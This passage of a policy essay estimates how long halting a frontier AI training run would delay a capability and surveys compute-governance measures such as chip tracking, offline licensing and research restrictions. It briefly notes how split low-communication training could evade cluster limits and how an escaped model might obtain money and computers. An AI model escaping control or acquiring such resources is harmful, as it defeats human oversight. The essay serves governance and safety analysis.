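Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3× to 60×. Ho and colleagues (2024) give the lowest, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Ho's later work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives 6×. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a figure below this range, about 1.6× a year with model size and data held fixed, which leaves out any gain from better data.

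| Yearly reduction in compute | Estimate | Wait for a cluster one-tenth the size | Gain from 90 days of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 4.9 years | 1.1× |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 1.3× |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 1.6× |
| 16× | Scher, median | 10 months | 2.0× |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average | 7 months | 2.7× |

Scher identified the models that had reached a given benchmark score with the least compute so far, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Each score level had only a handful of such models, and the estimated declines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. He expects 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×. One critic called the method unreliable, but still forecast that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

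Anson Ho reviews these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and shows how easily such calculations go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute requirements kept falling fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year. Ho's best guess is that they fall 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The wait for the smaller cluster would then be about a year, but could range from seven months to more than three years.

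The faster estimates are for catching up with a model that already exists. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of that model's training compute. Scher adds that developers try harder once someone has shown a capability is possible. If the halted run would have been the first to reach a capability, nobody has a finished model to learn from, and the wait may be longer than these estimates imply.

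Small clusters may also benefit less from new methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At small scales, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. But their largest models had only 29 million weights. A tenth of a frontier cluster could train far larger models, so the effect probably matters much less to someone with that much compute than to someone with a few hundred chips.

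The delay would also be shorter if the smaller cluster grew. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would increase tenfold in two years, or about 3.2× a year. If the cluster grew at that rate and methods improved by 6× a year, it would catch up in about 9 months instead of 15.

The owner doesn't have to wait for the full tenfold reduction. Suppose the original run would have taken 100 days and methods improve by 3× a year. Waiting 2.1 years and then training for 100 days finishes the model after 2.4 years. Starting after one year and training for 11 months finishes it after 1.9 years.

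A checkpoint shortens the delay even more. If the developer still has one from day 60, the remaining 40 days of work take 400 days (13 months) on a tenth of the chips. The developer can start at once, without better methods, and finish sooner than a run from scratch would under either the 3× or the 6× estimate.

### Research during the halt

An order that stops one large run does not stop most research. The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% of its peak speed can perform in about 42 minutes. A researcher whose campus is closed can run experiments of that size on a rented server. Universities and rival companies also keep publishing methods that the halted developer can read.

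Some of the most useful work needs hardly any chips, so people can keep writing tasks, checking answers and building reinforcement learning environments throughout a halt. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

Small experiments are less useful for deciding what to do in a frontier run. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer that has lost its main campus can collect promising ideas but may not find out which work at large scale.

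AI systems could shorten the delay if they took over most of the research. Ho expects limited computing power to slow them down, but gives roughly a 15% chance that automating AI research would bring a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. At that speed, a cluster one-tenth the size would be enough for the same training run after about ten weeks.

### How far behind the rivals are

Halting the leading developer delays the feared capability only until another developer reaches it. If the halt delays the leader by 90 days and its closest rival is 50 days behind, the capability arrives only 50 days later than it would have without the halt.

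The lead now changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. GPT-4 held first place for about a year. Since February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and models have held first place for a median of about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models, and a company may sometimes have replaced its own model at the top, so seven weeks is a rough guide and may understate how far one company is ahead of the next.

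According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI found gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The gap for published models may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured gap of four months could therefore be seven or eight. However, the private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run published models through hosting companies whose versions may perform worse.

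Even eight months is short compared with most of the waits in the table. Someone who wants the capability that a halted run would have produced may therefore get it sooner by waiting for a published model than by training one on a small cluster. They may not need much hardware to run it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

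All these gaps come from a period in which the leaders kept releasing models. Their rivals could study those models and, in some cases, train on their outputs. If a halt prevents the leading model from being built, rivals lose that help and might take longer than usual to reach the same capability. Nobody has measured how much longer, and losing that help would barely slow a rival that is already training an equally capable model.

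### The jump after a halt

Opponents of pauses often argue that a halt stores up progress and then releases it all at once. While the run is stopped, researchers collect ideas and factories deliver more chips. When the order ends, the developer uses both to go straight to a much more capable model, skipping the models in between that might have given testers and the public some warning. Writers on AI safety call this stored potential an overhang.

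The jump in effective computing power when training resumes depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. If methods improve by 6× a year and the supply of chips grows tenfold in two years, then over a 90-day halt better methods multiply effective computing power by about 1.6 and additional chips by about 1.3, which together roughly double it. Over two years, the same rates multiply it by 36 × 10, or 360. A developer might skip one version after a 90-day halt and several generations after a two-year halt.

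The developer would have had the same ideas and chips without the halt, so the jump after the halt ends brings it back towards its old path and doesn't normally put it ahead. The real harm is a larger step between one model and the next, which officials can reduce by lifting the halt in stages. They could allow a run up to a certain amount of compute, test the resulting model, and only then allow a larger run.

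Researchers disagree about how many ideas a developer could accumulate during a halt and use afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as compute grows: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. If progress mostly comes from using more compute, stopping the largest runs also stops much of the progress, and the developer has few new ideas to use when training resumes. Ho finds this plausible but notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation, and a developer can stockpile data during a halt.

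The argument is a weak objection to halting a site for a few weeks or months. It is a serious objection to a halt of several years that leaves research and chip production unrestricted, so a government that wants a halt to last that long has a reason to restrict both.

### Measures that would make a halt last

Three papers consider how governments could extend a halt beyond one site. Barnett and colleagues (2025) list technical measures for a coordinated halt, and Barnett (2026) describes events that could make one impossible. Both papers come from MIRI, which favours a halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "pause button" for large training runs. One of its authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause.

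The readiness ratings in the table are from Barnett and colleagues and do not cover politics. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means the measure needs significant work, and "low" means it has no working prototype.

| Measure | What it would prevent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Training on chips the authorities don't know about | High for shipment records, low for chips that report their own location |
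| Moving chips to monitored sites | Training on scattered clusters | Medium for the move, high for inspections |
| Limits on training compute | Large runs at any campus | High for setting a limit, low for enforcing it inside the chip |
| Monitoring inference | Attacks and AI research by finished models | High for controls at the data center, low for checks in chips or software |
| Restricting research | Better methods that make small clusters sufficient | High for tracking key researchers, medium for banning and monitoring their work |

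Unsold chips are the easiest to track because only a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. Chips already in use are harder to find, and smuggled ones have no reliable paperwork. Barnett suggests that new chips should work only if their location can be verified. He also wants governments to restrict small buyers' purchases and offer them remote access to large data centers instead.

In Barnett's regime, every cluster above a certain size would move to a monitored data center. Most AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centers, so the remaining work is mainly moving smaller owners' clusters. Low-communication training could let a developer split a forbidden run among clusters below the size limit. Governments could respond by lowering the limit or capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, but either change would put more owners under supervision.

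A limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. If methods become 6× more efficient each year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^24 after a year to prevent the same capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using broad capability tests to measure what a given amount of compute can achieve.

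They also describe ways to build the limit into the hardware. With offline licensing, each chip is licensed for a fixed number of operations and stops or slows down after using them up. The owner then has to request a new licence, which an official can refuse. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can deliver the licence on a drive. Manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips through a software update within a year, although a skilled owner might get around it. Tamper-proof modules that count operations would be more secure but need several years of research.

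Another of their proposals would limit how many chips can exchange data quickly. It could be ready in less than a year, but they doubt its long-term value because methods like DiLoCo let distant clusters train together over slow links.

Barnett would not restrict inference as long as no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to recognise forbidden work or confirm that chips run only approved models. They would have to continue even after the model was deleted, because nobody can verify the deletion.

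Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research to hold back AI for more than "a few months". The table of waits supports this view, since for most of the rates it lists, a cluster one-tenth the size would be enough within about two years. He suggests tracking the relatively few people who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

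Governments could also limit the supply of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas like those that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. Barnett and colleagues consider halting all production of new AI chips, which they think could delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted soon enough. Rival states could check such a halt fairly easily because advanced chip factories are large, expensive and few. Existing chips would keep running, however, so the halt would do little about a training run already under way.

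### Cost, state power and feasibility

These measures would be expensive. Barnett and colleagues accept that the measures would also delay some of AI's benefits, though they think many useful narrow systems could continue. The cost would rise steeply if governments didn't trust the monitoring. As a last resort, Barnett writes, states could switch off their chips and let rivals inspect them. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks hold perhaps 17 million H100-equivalents. Idling them all would waste about $800 million of computing a day, at $2 per chip-hour. Investors who paid for new data centers because they expected progress to continue would also lobby against a halt.

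The objection about state power is at least as serious. Barnett and colleagues describe their measures as a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development". The measures include espionage, tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, surveillance of researchers' computers, and limits on the sale of powerful personal computers. A government could use the same tools against critics or to favour certain companies. Thierer has a similar fear about a mandatory kill switch. Kryś and colleagues add that spreading AI widely could protect people from political and economic domination, and keeping all large clusters under state supervision works against that.

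MIRI responds that governments would need far more intrusive controls if they waited until a dangerous model existed. That is probably true of inference monitoring, which would have to cover small clusters as well as large ones. But this argument justifies the measures only if such a model is likely to appear without them, and people who doubt that have little reason to accept permanent surveillance.

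A lasting halt also requires rival states to let inspectors in. They may refuse at military sites, and inspectors then couldn't tell whether there was a hidden cluster there. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. Its inspectors uncovered undeclared nuclear work in Iran, but the treaty didn't stop the weapons programme of North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors can also sample the physical traces of nuclear work, but a training run leaves no comparable trace once the chips are being used for another job.

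Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't solve the political problem. Their plan depends on international cooperation, public demand and technology that may not be ready in time. An official who wants a six-week halt at one company needs only inspectors at that company's sites, control of its checkpoints, and an order that covers all its chips, none of which requires a treaty.

### What a short delay can buy

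The usefulness of a short delay depends on whether someone has a definite task to finish, such as testing the halted checkpoint. Thorough tests might take a few weeks if the testers and their equipment are ready. METR and Redwood spent three weeks on their review inside OpenAI. If officials first have to find testers and negotiate access, most of a 45-day order could pass before testing begins.

The company can also secure the stored checkpoints within weeks. Repairing security across the whole company takes longer, and Anthropic set aside at least six weeks for its wider programme. Even partial work helps if it is done before the model is finished and worth stealing.

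A delay also gives other people time to prepare. If tests show that the halted model can break into widely used software, the developer can tell the maintainers, who can release fixes before a rival's model finds the same flaws. Barnett and colleagues suggest fail-safe mechanisms for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, in case AI causes failures that spread from one system to another. They also suggest stricter identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, to make it harder for an escaped model to obtain money and computers. Fixing one program may take days, but rebuilding a power company's controls can take much longer than a short halt.

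Negotiation is slower still. In a few weeks, the heads of several American companies might agree on a joint pause, or two governments might exchange the locations of their largest data centers, which Barnett sees as a useful early step. A treaty would take longer than that. The first START agreement was signed nine years after talks began.

Barnett and colleagues nevertheless include a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments first deal with an emergency and then start monitoring chips worldwide. A 90-day halt would give them time to send inspectors to known data centers and collect shipment records, neither of which needs new technology. It would probably be too short for offline licensing, and far too short for tamper-proof chips. Operation Warp Speed, the US program that helped deliver COVID-19 vaccines within a year, shows how fast a government can move with enough money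 and a clear goal. But Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that nearly everyone wanted a vaccine, while AI developers and rival states have conflicting interests.

A few weeks is enough when engineers know what to repair and how to test the repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks, and OpenAI needed 11 days to fix the flaws it found in September. Problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as making a model reliably follow its developers' intentions, need longer. An official can tell which case applies by asking the developer for a list of tasks, a test for each one, and a completion date. If the tasks will take six months and a rival is two months behind, halting one company will not provide enough time. The official would then have to bring the rival into the halt or put the effort into defences that work against any company's model.
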